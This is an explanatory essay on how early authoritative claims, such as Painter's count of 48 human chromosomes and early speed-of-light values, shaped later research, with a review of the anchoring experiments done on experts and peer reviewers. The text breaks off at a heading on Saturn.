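# How first authoritative claims shape later research in expert communities

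## What does it mean for a first claim to shape a field?

Researchers take most of what they believe about their subject from earlier work, and they tend not to reopen a question that has been answered convincingly unless they have a strong reason to. Psychologists, historians, economists and students of scientific publishing have all studied the effects of this habit, and much of their work concerns first authoritative claims. A first authoritative claim is the first answer to a question that a field treats as settled, whether or not it was the first proposed. Trusting such a claim saves work when it is right but can prolong the error when it is wrong, and it is often hard to tell how much of the error's persistence comes from bias and how much from good sense.

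### The count of human chromosomes

A normal human cell holds 46 chromosomes, the threadlike bodies that carry the genes. From the early 1920s until 1956, nearly every biologist believed it held 48.

Cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, had been counting human chromosomes since the 1890s. According to *Human Chromosomes*, a historian's account (Kevles, 1985), the early totals were around 24 because the counters used tissue from corpses, in which chromosomes quickly clump. The science-history magazine Distillations reports that guesses made before 1923 ranged from 8 to 64. In 1912 the Belgian Hans von Winiwarter, using fresh tissue from surgery, reported 47 for men and 48 for women, but most of his colleagues seem to have regarded the result as an oddity.

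The lasting count of 48 human chromosomes came from Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, who obtained the testes of three castrated patients from a state institution and put them in fixing fluid within a minute. In May 1921, *The Y-Chromosome in Mammals* (Painter, 1921) gave a range of 45 to 48 and added that he had found only 46 in his clearest cells. He had seen both an X and a Y chromosome, so he expected an even total, either 46 or 48, and he offered samples to any experienced cytologist who wanted to check his work. By the middle of that year he was telling a colleague that his best counts gave 48. Kevles suggests he was confident partly because 48 matched Winiwarter's figure for women and because he counted 24 in cells that should carry half the full set. *Theophilus Shickel Painter* (Glass, 1990), a memoir by a former student, records that some cells seemed to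 show 48 and others 46, and that Painter went by his "best cell". He published in full in 1923, and other laboratories confirmed his count.

The correction came from Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, plant cytologists at Lund in Sweden, in *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956). They took cultured lung cells from four human embryos and added colchicine, a plant alkaloid that halts cells in mid-division, when the chromosomes are visible. They put the cells in a dilute solution for a minute or two, which swelled them and let the chromosomes drift apart. Then they squashed the cells flat instead of slicing them, as Painter's generation had. They counted 46 chromosomes in all but four of 265 dividing cells, but declined to announce 46 as the human number until somebody had checked the cells that give rise to sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton, at Harwell in England, soon confirmed the count in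 fresh human tissue, and researchers changed their minds "almost overnight" (Martin and Lynch, 2009, *Counting Things and People*).

### What the 48 changed, and what it did not

Historians attribute the long miscount of human chromosomes to cytological technique and preconception, both of which appear in the subtitle of Kottler's *From 48 to 46* (1974). Judging how much each explains is easier if we look separately at the questions researchers asked, the results they published and how long the mistake lasted.

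There is fairly good evidence that the accepted count of 48 human chromosomes influenced which questions researchers asked. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, a cytologist in Texas, found by accident that a dilute rinse spread human chromosomes out clearly. Kevles reports that he used the new slides to study the chromosomes' structure, not to check their number. Tjio and Levan had also set out to study structure. The most serious consequence was probably in medicine. Also in 1952, Ursula Mittwoch at the Galton Laboratory in London examined sex cells from a man with Down's syndrome to see whether a chromosomal fault caused the condition. She counted 24, half of 48, so the chromosomes seemed normal. Against the correct norm of 23, half of 46, the same count would have pointed to an extra chromosome, which Jérôme Lejeune and his colleagues in Paris found in 1959.

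There is a more ordinary explanation for the neglect, though. Martin and Lynch observe that in Painter's day the human chromosome number mattered mainly for catalogues of species, where 48 was good enough. Exact counts became urgent only when clinicians began to look for chromosomal causes of disease. Leo Sachs did recount the chromosomes in 1952, and he also found 48.

The best-known story about publication concerns a second group at Lund. Tjio and Levan write that, after they had reached their own conclusion, Eva Hansen-Melander told them about a study of embryonic liver cells she had done the previous spring with Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander. The three had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and suspended the study because they were "unable to find all the 48 human chromosomes in their material". The report is second-hand but credible, because Tjio and Levan heard it from a member of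 the team within a year and had seen photographs that clearly showed 46.

The motive is less certain. In a popular retelling, Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes*, the Melanders were convinced that Painter was wrong and asked Levan to investigate. This does not fit well with the order of events in the 1956 paper. Maj Hultén, a student at Lund at the time, told Harper (2004), in *Interview with Professor Maj A Hulten*, that the Melanders never spoke to Levan. Her memory is not a reliable guide either. Arnason (2006), in *50 years after*, compared the participants' recollections with the laboratory's logbook and found no support there for her dates or Tjio's. It is reasonable to accept that a team saw 46, stopped and published nothing, but it remains open whether they distrusted their slides or only hesitated to contradict the textbooks.

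In a similar case, the reason is better documented. In 1955 the physician Paul Polani and the anatomist Gordon Thomas, in London, tried to count the chromosomes of women with Turner's syndrome, who typically have a single X. They counted 45 in one sample, the correct total for a woman with one X, but mistrusted the result. Kevles writes that this was partly because it conflicted with the accepted count of 48. The other part of the reason was that they had few cells, all of them poor.

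Expectation cannot fully explain why thirty-three years passed between Painter's full report and the correction. Researchers of his generation cut tissue into thin slices, which could split a chromosome between two slices and lead them to count it twice. Hsu later looked at one of Painter's slides, could make nothing of it, and was amazed that Painter had come so close. Glass offers another possible explanation, that patients with mental disorders sometimes do have extra chromosomes. This may explain Painter's count, but it does little to explain why colleagues, including a team that collected its samples at the foot of the gallows, also found 48 in other people's tissue.

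Hsu first had good chromosome spreads in April 1952, so on a strict reading, expectation alone delayed the correction for less than four years. On a looser reading, the delay was longer, because maize researchers had long used smears instead of slices, and human cytologists who thought the chromosome number was settled had little reason to borrow the technique.

### Anchoring, path dependence and lock-in

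Three terms recur in discussions of such cases, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

*Anchoring* is the pull of an individual's judgement towards a value or opinion they met earlier, beyond what it justifies as evidence. Hsu's account of his 1952 slides comes closest to an admission of it. He recalled that in many cells "I had difficulty in getting the count to equal 48", but he still arrived at 48. Tjio and Levan thought that one of his published photographs agreed better with 46. Hsu's account should be treated with some caution because he gave it after he knew the right answer, but the photograph was in print by 1953.

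*Path dependence* means that where a process ends up depends on the order of early events. It is a property of a whole community's history, and it can arise without any error of judgement. Usually nobody can test whether a field would now stand elsewhere had another claim come first. Here one can at least make a decent guess, because Painter's clearest cells supported the rival answer, 46. If he had trusted them and published 46 in 1923, his successors, working with the same murky slices, would probably have confirmed it just as readily, and the textbooks would have been right for three decades, partly by luck. Either way, the field would have settled on 46 by 1957, once people could see the cells clearly. The first claim affected how the field reached that answer and how long it took, but not the answer itself. Coming early was also not enough to shape the field, since Winiwarter's 47 came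 a decade before Painter's 48 and never won general acceptance.

*Lock-in* is a state that a community does not leave although a better alternative is available. A mistake can therefore last a long time without being lock-in. Cytologists' miscount of human chromosomes qualifies for at most the years from 1952 to 1956. Before then, they had no way to see the chromosomes clearly and so no better count to adopt, and once Tjio and Levan provided one, they accepted it within months.

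### Four routes from a claim to a field

A first claim has no force of its own, so any effect has to travel through something that people do.

The most obvious way a first claim shapes a field is through individual judgement. A cytologist who sees an L-shaped smudge has to decide whether it is one bent chromosome or two straight ones. If the running total is 47, the cytologist will be tempted to choose whichever reading gives the expected 48. Painter knew of this danger and, as Martin and Lynch report, finished each drawing before he counted it. This was a sensible precaution, but he still had to decide what was one chromosome and what was two while he was drawing.

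**Copying** a claim doesn't require looking at the evidence. Glass admits that the figure of 48 went into dozens of textbooks, including one of his own. Copying may be rational for each person who does it. Economists use the term *information cascade* for cases where people reasonably follow earlier choices and so stop adding evidence of their own, and formal models show how a cascade can settle on the wrong answer. In a related process, *cumulative advantage*, early attention, whatever its cause, attracts more attention.

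Journals and funders add **selection** by deciding which work gets published and which gets money. If they favour results that agree with the accepted answer, published work will show more agreement than exists among laboratories. *Publication bias* means selecting results by what they show rather than by how well researchers obtained them. In the chromosome story, there is no well-known case of a journal rejecting a count of 46, and the Melanders and Polani did the selecting themselves before any editor was involved.

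The remaining route is **shared methods or data**, which does not depend on researchers' psychology. If every laboratory slices the same kind of tissue and stains it the same way, every laboratory inherits the same *systematic error*, which shifts all of a method's results in the same direction and does not shrink with more data. Even perfectly open-minded counters would then agree on a wrong count.

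In the chromosome case, at least two of these routes worked together. Blurred slices explain why counts varied (Painter's ran from 45 to 48), but not why so many people reported exactly 48. The method left room for several answers, and expectation led people to settle on 48. Hiding the expected number from the counter removes the influence of expectation but doesn't correct for a bad fixative.

Expectations still played a part in 1956. Tjio and Levan disregarded low counts as coming from damaged cells, and suggested that their four doubtful cells with 47 or 48 chromosomes might contain strays pressed in from elsewhere on the slide. Painter had similarly attributed a count of fifty to chromosomes cut in two, in a 1924 paper on mammalian cells that were probably not human. Martin and Lynch conclude that fuzzy criteria let counts conform to what people expect, whether the expected number is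 48 or 46. Discarding awkward cells therefore doesn't prove bias by itself. The two cases differ in the quality of the remaining evidence.

### When deference is sound reasoning

Someone who sees 46 once and still believes 48 may be reasoning well. The standard way to show this is with a *prior*, the probability a person gives a claim before considering new evidence.

In an invented example, a cytologist in 1930 is 95 per cent confident that human cells have 48 chromosomes and gives 46 the other 5 per cent, so her odds on 48 are 19 to 1. She then counts 46 in a cell. She would get this count half the time if the true number were 46, and perhaps a fifth of the time if it were 48, because chromosomes overlap or go missing. The count is therefore 2.5 times likelier if 46 is right, and the odds on 48 fall to 7.6 to 1, or about 88 per cent. She should still believe 48 and suspect a problem with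 the slide. But if three more cells each give an independent count of 46, the four counts together cut her original odds by a factor of about 39, and 46 becomes roughly twice as likely as 48.

Deference goes wrong here in two ways. First, a cytologist may treat each 46 as a failed preparation and recount until she gets 48. Each dismissal looks defensible, but the contrary evidence never accumulates, and she is still 95 per cent confident in 48 when she reaches the fourth cell. Hsu's difficulty in getting to 48 looks like an example of this. The second error is harder to notice because it lies in the prior itself. If ten laboratories have confirmed Painter's count, 95 per cent may seem modest. But if all ten knew his answer and used his technique, their agreement is worth much less than ten separate counts, and a cytologist who treats them as independent has overrated the claim before she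 touches the microscope. She could do this honestly, since a published confirmation seldom shows what its author hoped to find.

The fact that experts stayed close to an early answer shows little by itself. We also need to know how good the early evidence was, how independent the later support was, and whether people kept track of results that didn't fit.

### An old suspicion

Francis Bacon argued in the *Novum Organum* (1620) that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. In his example, hosts show a man a temple painting of people who made vows and survived shipwreck, and he asks where he can see those who drowned after their vows. Bacon thought this tendency did more harm in the sciences, where the first conclusion "colors and brings into conformity with itself all that come after". He considered it a weakness of human nature in general,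 so his diagnosis concerns individual judgement.

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin described a more personal version in 1890. He wrote that an investigator who thinks of an explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child. The explanation goes from tentative to adopted, and finally becomes a "ruling theory". From then on, the investigator unconsciously magnifies the facts that fit it and neglects the others. Chamberlin's remedy was to work with several hypotheses at once. His account fits Painter, who defended his own number, better than Hsu, who leaned towards 48 even though it was not his.

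Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and bacteriologist, looked for the explanation in the group rather than the individual mind. His 1935 book on the origin of a scientific fact traced the history of syphilis and the blood test for it. Fleck argued that a community of researchers, which he called a "thought collective", trains its members to see in a particular way. When an observation does not fit, members may find the contradiction unthinkable, fail to see it, keep quiet about it, or work hard to explain it away. His list, published two decades before Tjio and Levan's work, fairly describes how cytologists treated their counts of 46 chromosomes.

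Thomas Kuhn, who acknowledged Fleck, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. He argued that a mature science works within a "paradigm", a shared achievement from which researchers learn which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Unlike Bacon, Kuhn thought science needed this effect on its questions. Researchers who take a framework for granted can develop it in fine detail, and only someone with a precise expectation will notice when nature departs from it. Tjio and Levan wrote that they were surprised to find 46 human chromosomes, which they could hardly have been without expecting another number, 48. But the same expectation had led the Melanders' group to put its slides away.

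## Do experts anchor on the first number or opinion they meet?

Bacon and Chamberlin both thought that a first opinion takes hold in a person's mind. Psychologists have been testing a narrow version of that idea since the 1970s, usually with numbers and on amateurs. Fewer studies have tested judges, doctors and scientists.

### The experiment and its explanations

In the standard experiment, a researcher randomly shows people either a high number or a low one, then asks them all the same question. Because the assignment is random, any gap between the two groups' answers comes from the number, apart from luck. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described anchoring in 1974, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The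 median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among people who got a 65. The difference between the medians was 20 points, a little over a third of the 55-point difference between the wheel numbers.

A number from a wheel of fortune is no evidence about the United Nations, so its entire effect on people's estimates is anchoring. Many experiments on experts use anchors that carry some evidence, such as an asking price or a colleague's estimate, so it is often hard to tell how much of the effect is justified.

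Tversky and Kahneman gave the oldest explanation of anchoring, *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, where water freezes, and work downwards. Because a range of values seems plausible, people who start above it stop near the top and people who start below it stop near the bottom. Experts should have a narrower range and so end up closer to the truth.

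According to the theory of *selective accessibility*, anchoring starts earlier, when people ask themselves whether the anchor could be right. They search their memory for facts that would make it right, and those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate. Of the theories, this one is closest to Bacon's complaint. Expertise may not help much, because experts know more facts that could support the anchor.

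*Scale distortion* is a shallower process, in which the anchor changes how people use numbers but not what they believe about the thing they are judging. After someone has thought about a 900-kilo bull, 200 kilos sounds light, so they give a higher number for a pig's weight even though their idea of the pig hasn't changed. The difference matters a good deal for scientists, because selective accessibility would skew the evidence they consider. Scale distortion would skew only figures they have to guess, so instrument readings should be fairly safe from it.

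Psychologists still disagree about which explanation of anchoring is right. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), judged that the evidence favoured neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), consider selective accessibility refuted and also tested insufficient adjustment. If people move away from an anchor over time, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. In four preregistered studies with 898 people, it did not. In the study on river lengths, the average estimate was nearly 1,600 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones. A time limit did not significantly change that gap, although the hurried group finished in about half the time. When the researchers had people answer on a visual scale or choose between two options,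 the anchoring disappeared. A bias that depends this much on the answer format may not carry over easily to scientists' work in the laboratory.

### How strong is it, and does knowledge help?

The broadest estimate comes from Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*. It pools 2,601 effects from earlier studies, about half of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The average effect, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.825, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, 0.825 means that a random person from the high-anchor group gives a larger number than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if anchors had no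 effect.

The average anchoring effect stays large after a correction for extensive publication bias, but it varies a lot between studies. The evidence suggested that the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor came from a random source, when it measured something different from the answer, and when people saw it without comparing it with anything. Incentives and training against bias also reduced the effect.

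Knowledge probably also reduces anchoring. The preprint *50 Years of Anchoring* listed it as a factor, but the abstract of the journal version does not mention it. In a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, those who thought they knew more about a question anchored less. People rated their own knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or confidence reduced the anchoring. The same experiment showed weaker anchoring on numbers that were less informative about the answer, which is partly what sensible people should do.

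This is mixed news for science. Researchers have knowledge and a strong incentive to be right. But a first authoritative claim, unlike a number from a wheel, answers the question the researcher is asking, in the same units, and has some evidence behind it.

### Estate agents, judges and doctors

Early studies suggested that expertise gave little protection against anchoring. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to value a house, giving different agents different asking prices. The agents' valuations followed the asking price, much as amateurs' did. This result is less damning than people sometimes suggest, because an asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth.

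In 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues reported that legal professionals were influenced even by a number that appeared to be random. In one experiment, participants threw secretly loaded dice to determine the prison sentence that the prosecutor would demand, then decided on a sentence themselves. Those whose dice gave a higher demand passed longer sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate effects of between 0.71 and 0.83 for the paper's three experiments, on a scale close to Hedges' g. These are about average for anchoring in general. However, the experiments had only 42, 39 and 52 participants, so the true effects could be anywhere from slight to very large.

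The overall evidence in law is a little less dramatic. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals or law students. The average effect was 0.58 in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in those that compared a high anchor with a low one. Correcting for publication bias cut these to 0.40 and 0.62. Professionals anchored somewhat less than laypeople under both designs (0.49 against 0.64, and 0.84 against 0.94), but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is also rough, since the two groups mostly judged different cases in different studies.

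Mayer and Rebholz, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* (2025), avoided that problem by creating the experts. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people in total, they trained some participants in a perceptual estimation task and left others untrained. The trained participants anchored less. Other evidence suggests that experts also respond differently to an anchor's precision. In five experiments, Loschelder and colleagues found that a very precise number influenced amateurs more but lost some of its effect on experts.

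The training result may not extend to science, though. Training for an estimation task makes people better at estimating, but scientific training also teaches the accepted answers. A cytologist in 1940, for example, was taught that humans have 48 chromosomes. This expertise should help against an arbitrary number, but it may do nothing against a wrong one that the whole field teaches.

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied patients with known heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. Doctors were about a third less likely to test for a clot when the note written on arrival mentioned heart failure. Patients with and without the mention turned out to have clots equally often over the next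 30 days, so the note does not seem to have been a good reason to test less.

The notes were not randomly assigned, however. JournalFeed, a digest of medical research, points out that the two groups of patients differed in several ways, including the share previously hospitalised for a flare-up of heart failure (43.6 per cent against 25.5 per cent). It also objects that some of the tests counted as checks for a clot have other uses. The study is good evidence that an early label is associated with a narrower search, but weaker evidence that the label causes it.

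### Scientists judging papers

Researchers can use peer review to run experiments on anchoring in scientists, because reviewers score their first impression of a paper and then receive new information. Authors often complain that reviewers never change their minds. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, fewer than one in ten review scores changed after the authors replied.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, examined whether reviewers anchor on their first scores. They had 108 researchers, nearly all doctoral students in computing fields, review the same invented paper, whose main result appeared in an animated figure. Half of the reviewers first saw the figure frozen on a frame that showed almost no improvement over the baseline (2.23 against 2.21 on a five-point scale). After they had given their scores, the experimenter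 pretended to discover a technical fault and had them reload the page. The working animation rose to 2.63, and the reviewers could revise their scores. The pretended fault gave them no reason to punish the authors for a mistake. The other half saw the working version from the start.

The revised scores matched those of the control group. The average overall score rose from 5.5 to 5.9 out of ten after the correction, against 6.0 among the controls. The revised average for how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions was very slightly above the controls'. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, so a group may adjust by about the right amount on average even when few of its members change their minds.

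This trial cannot rule out partial anchoring. Liu and colleagues report the chance that a random control reviewer scored the paper higher than a random reviewer from the other group, with 0.5 meaning no difference. For the overall score, it was 0.59 before the correction and 0.50 after it. But the confidence interval for the second estimate runs from 0.40 to 0.61. That includes 0.59, roughly the result if nobody had revised anything, so the overall scores cannot rule out even total anchoring. The scores for evidence are more informative because the frozen figure had lowered them more. There the chance was 0.64 before the correction, and the confidence interval afterwards ends at 0.59. This rules out reviewers sticking entirely to their first scores, but not reviewers making only half of the correction they should have made.

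The setting also limits the result. Each session was a half-hour video call, so reviewers had held their first opinion for only minutes and had not defended it to colleagues, taught it or built any work on it. There was a hint that reviewers who felt unsure of their judgement did stay closer to their first scores, but it came from only 13 reviewers in each group.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, ran a much bigger trial inside a real conference, the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), to test whether the first person to speak in a discussion sways the rest. It covered 2,797 reviewers and 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. The organisers emailed the most favourable reviewer of a randomly chosen half of the papers, and the harshest reviewer of the other half,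 asking them to open the discussion. The emails worked fairly well, as the most favourable reviewer opened 53 per cent of discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second.

Whether the favourable or the harsh reviewer was asked to open the discussion made no detectable difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 21 per cent of papers when the favourable reviewer was asked and 25 per cent when the harsh one was, the opposite of what herding would produce. Based on the confidence interval, asking the favourable reviewer to open could have raised acceptance by at most about one percentage point. Many reviewers ignored the request, so the effect of actually having a favourable opener could be two or three times larger, but that is still small. This null result is much stronger than the one from the half-hour sessions.

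The trial answers a narrower question, though, because the opening comment was not the first opinion the reviewers met. Every reviewer had already read the paper and written an independent review before the discussion opened, and could read the others' reviews. It shows that people who have already formed a view don't simply follow whoever speaks first. They are in a very different position from a student who meets a textbook figure before seeing any data.

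Reviewers do move their scores towards each other's. In the ICML trial, the scores for each paper drew together during the discussion, around the average of the initial scores and regardless of who had opened it. In *Social Influence among Experts* (2019), Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers invented scores, presented as those of other reviewers. Liu and colleagues report that 47 per cent of the reviewers then changed their own scores. These changes aren't evidence of bias on their own, since a colleague's score is information that a sensible reviewer should give some weight. They also count against the idea that experts cling to their own first number. But they mean the scores are no longer independent. Stelmakh and colleagues cite several studies in which discussion made the members of a panel agree more with each other, but not with a second panel that had discussed the same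 submission.

*Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (Bornmann and Ganser, 2025), the largest of these studies, did find anchoring among scientists. It asked 12,041 researchers to rate a well-known paper that they had once cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some had received a random access code between 1 and 99, and first had to say whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than that number. Every ten points on the code added about one point to the rating, or 0.7 of a point if the researchers knew what the code was for. Bornmann and Ganser fairly call this effect small, since ratings shifted by about a tenth of the difference between codes, compared with over a third in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. Still, a code of 95 instead of 5 would raise a rating by about nine points, half the usual spread between ratings. Researchers who knew the paper well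 were not noticeably less affected than those who barely knew it.

Some respondents saw the paper's real citation count instead, and it had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that citation counts don't matter, because the count shown for any one paper could range only from its total after three years to its total after five. The data are still consistent with an effect of up to about 0.8 of a point for every ten citations.

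In their previous survey, reported in *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers*, Bornmann, Ganser and Tekles (2023) asked people only to type in the access code, and it had no effect on the ratings. The difference between the surveys suggests that an arbitrary number has little effect unless people use it in a comparison. Researchers who measure something with a known value make such a comparison almost automatically.

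### Can a bias of minutes explain an error of decades?

The experiments give a rough idea of how strong anchoring is, and anchoring of that strength on an otherwise clear count is not enough to explain why almost every cytologist reported 48 chromosomes. Suppose that each cytologist would have counted 46 without any influence, but drifted towards the textbook's 48 by a little over a third of the distance, as people did with the wheel. Each count would be a whole number, but the average would have been about 46.7. With the pull that Bornmann and Ganser measured, it would have been about 46.2. Anyone who compared the published counts would have noticed that they did not fit 48.

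The effect also fades if each new researcher starts from the latest published average instead of the old textbook figure. The same pull then leaves an error of 0.7 of a chromosome after one round and less than 0.1 after three. For half of the original error to survive ten rounds, every researcher would have to move about 93 per cent of the way towards the previous value. None of the averages in these experiments comes close to that.

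The bias could matter much more than this arithmetic suggests when an observation is ambiguous or the anchor is repeated. If a smudge on a slide is hard to read, even a weak bias may be enough to decide the count, and to do so in the same direction every time. A textbook that keeps printing 48 gives each new class of students the same anchor, even if the effect fades quickly within any one class.

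These studies also didn't follow scientists who had believed something for twenty years and staked their reputations on it. Their attachment may well be stronger than anything a random access code can produce. But scientists eventually retire, so a mistake can outlive the people who first made it only if someone teaches it to their successors and the successors lack the means or the motive to check it.

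## Do scientific measurements stay close to the first accepted value?

Experiments on anchoring usually last a few minutes, but physicists and astronomers have measured some quantities repeatedly for a century or more. They publish most results with an estimate of the error. We now know many of these quantities far more accurately, so we can check whether the earlier results were closer to the truth or to the textbook value of the time.

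A stated error such as ± 6 usually means that the true value should lie within 6 units of the result about 68 per cent of the time, if the experimenters have judged their errors correctly. Even good measurements should therefore differ somewhat from one another. When measurements from the same period agree more closely than expected from their stated errors, physicists call this a *bandwagon effect*. Despite the name, shared methods or data can produce this pattern without experimenters following one another.

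### The speed of light

In 1929 the American physicist Albert Michelson began to measure the speed of light near Laguna Beach, California. He sent a beam from a rotating mirror to a fixed one and back. The rotating mirror turned slightly during the trip, which shifted the returning image, so he could calculate the speed from the size of the shift. Michelson died early in the project, but Francis Pease and Fred Pearson took almost 3,000 readings over two years and published the result in 1935. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists the main values from the next two decades.

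| Year | Source of the value | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |
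| 1957 | International Scientific Radio Union | 299,792.5 ± 0.4 |

Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values for the constants of physics, gave a speed of light that was wrong by 16.5 km/s, about four times his stated error. The error was only one part in 18,000, but it caused problems during the Second World War for engineers working on Oboe, a British radar system that guided bombers by timing radio signals. They found that the official speed gave consistently wrong distances, and removed most of the discrepancy by using 299,787.6 km/s instead. Carl Aslakson ran into a similar problem when he adapted an American system, Shoran, for land surveying. He checked his equipment and calculations for faults and, as a last resort, worked out what speed would make the radar distances match the ground surveys. Mary Jane Camplair had meanwhile analysed the same discrepancy for the Army Map Service,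 and her correction implied a speed of 299,792.3 km/s.

In 1957 Birge looked back at eight of the older results, which six investigators had obtained by four different methods. On average the results agreed with one another twice as well as their errors predicted. He thought it unlikely that four methods would all have systematic errors of the same size in the same direction. He proposed that an experimenter starts with many instrumental problems, which put the result far from the accepted value. The experimenter then looks for the sources of these problems and stops once the result comes close to that value.

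Measurements can stay close to an accepted value without anyone cheating. Suppose an apparatus has six faults, some of which raise the result and some of which lower it. The experimenter repairs them one at a time, and the result changes with each repair. If he stops when it reaches the accepted value of 299,776, the remaining faults together produce the difference between that value and the true one. This effect is stronger than the anchoring in psychologists' experiments, which moves an estimate only part of the way toward the anchor. An experimenter who stops at the accepted value can match it exactly, so the error need not shrink from one generation to the next.

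The jump after 1947 was less surprising than it looks, though. The 1935 paper reported an average deviation of ± 11. Birge got ± 6 by dividing the readings into a narrow peak of "good" observations and a broad spread of "bad" ones, and counting only the good. If we use the spread of all the readings, ± 13.3, the modern value differs from the 1935 result by less than one and a half times that error.

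But a larger error for the 1935 result does not explain why the others agreed with it. If the four measurements from 1935 to 1941 had been independent and their errors correct, they would have agreed as closely as they do in the table only about one time in 85. Raising the 1935 error from ± 6 to ± 13.3 lowers the chance to about one in 110.

Anderson published 299,764 in 1937, and Hüttel published 299,768 in 1940. The figures in the table include a correction for the way light travels through air, which Birge suggested later. With the values as first published, the chance of such close agreement is about one in nine, which is hardly remarkable. The correction was sound, and it moved both results towards the true value as well as the accepted one. Still, Anderson evidently did not keep searching in 1937 until he had matched the 1935 result exactly. Birge had more results to go on than these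 four, so this doesn't refute him, but the agreement that impressed people came partly from his own correction to the results he compiled. He had already proposed 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, based partly on Pease and Pearson's preliminary data.

### Did the electron's charge creep upwards?

The best-known story about a bandwagon effect comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops fall, and his answer was slightly too low. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the last until the values settled at the right number. He said that people looked for errors when their results were far above Millikan's and looked less hard when their results were close to his.

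Feynman gave no reference. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), a post on a scientific programming website, lists the published values its author could obtain. The modern value is 1.6022 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

| Year | Who | Method | Value (10⁻¹⁹ C) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 | 0.0030 |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 | 0.0032 |
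| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Birge | Review | 1.5911 | 0.0016 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.6028 | 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 | 0.0002 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 1.6030 | 0.0010 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 1.5850 | 0.0027 |
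| 1936 | Birge | X-ray | 1.6021 | 0.0002 |
| 1937 | Birge | Review | 1.6021 | 0.0002 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 | 0.0017 |
| 1937 | Robinson | Review | 1.6021 | 0.0003 |

The measured value of the electron's charge stayed near Millikan's until 1929 and took only one intermediate step before 1931, after which the X-ray results all lie within 0.001 of the modern figure. The rise came mostly from the new method. Physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, worked out from this how many atoms there are in a given mass, and used that number to calculate the electron's charge.

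The oil-drop results don't drift gradually either. Kellström's 1936 value was too high, and Bäcklin and Flemberg's, from the same year, was even lower than Millikan's. The two values differ by nearly five times their combined error, whereas a bandwagon effect would tend to bring results together.

Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, put Millikan's error at 0.6 per cent, or three standard deviations, and attribute it to a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same viscosity value would have repeated the error, even if his reputation had not influenced them.

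Wadlund's 1928 measurement is the best candidate for Feynman's mechanism. He used X-rays and still got almost exactly Millikan's number, more than four times his stated error below the modern value. Bäcklin's value a year later was also low, but the modern value lies well within its error. These two results are weak evidence for Feynman's story.

However, the compilation has no entries between 1917 and 1928, and its author had trouble finding some of the references. A series of oil-drop measurements from the 1920s, each slightly higher than the last, would support Feynman's account. Until someone finds one, the story is a poor example of a bandwagon effect, even if the behaviour he described is real.

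### Saturn, a magnet and a broken symmetry

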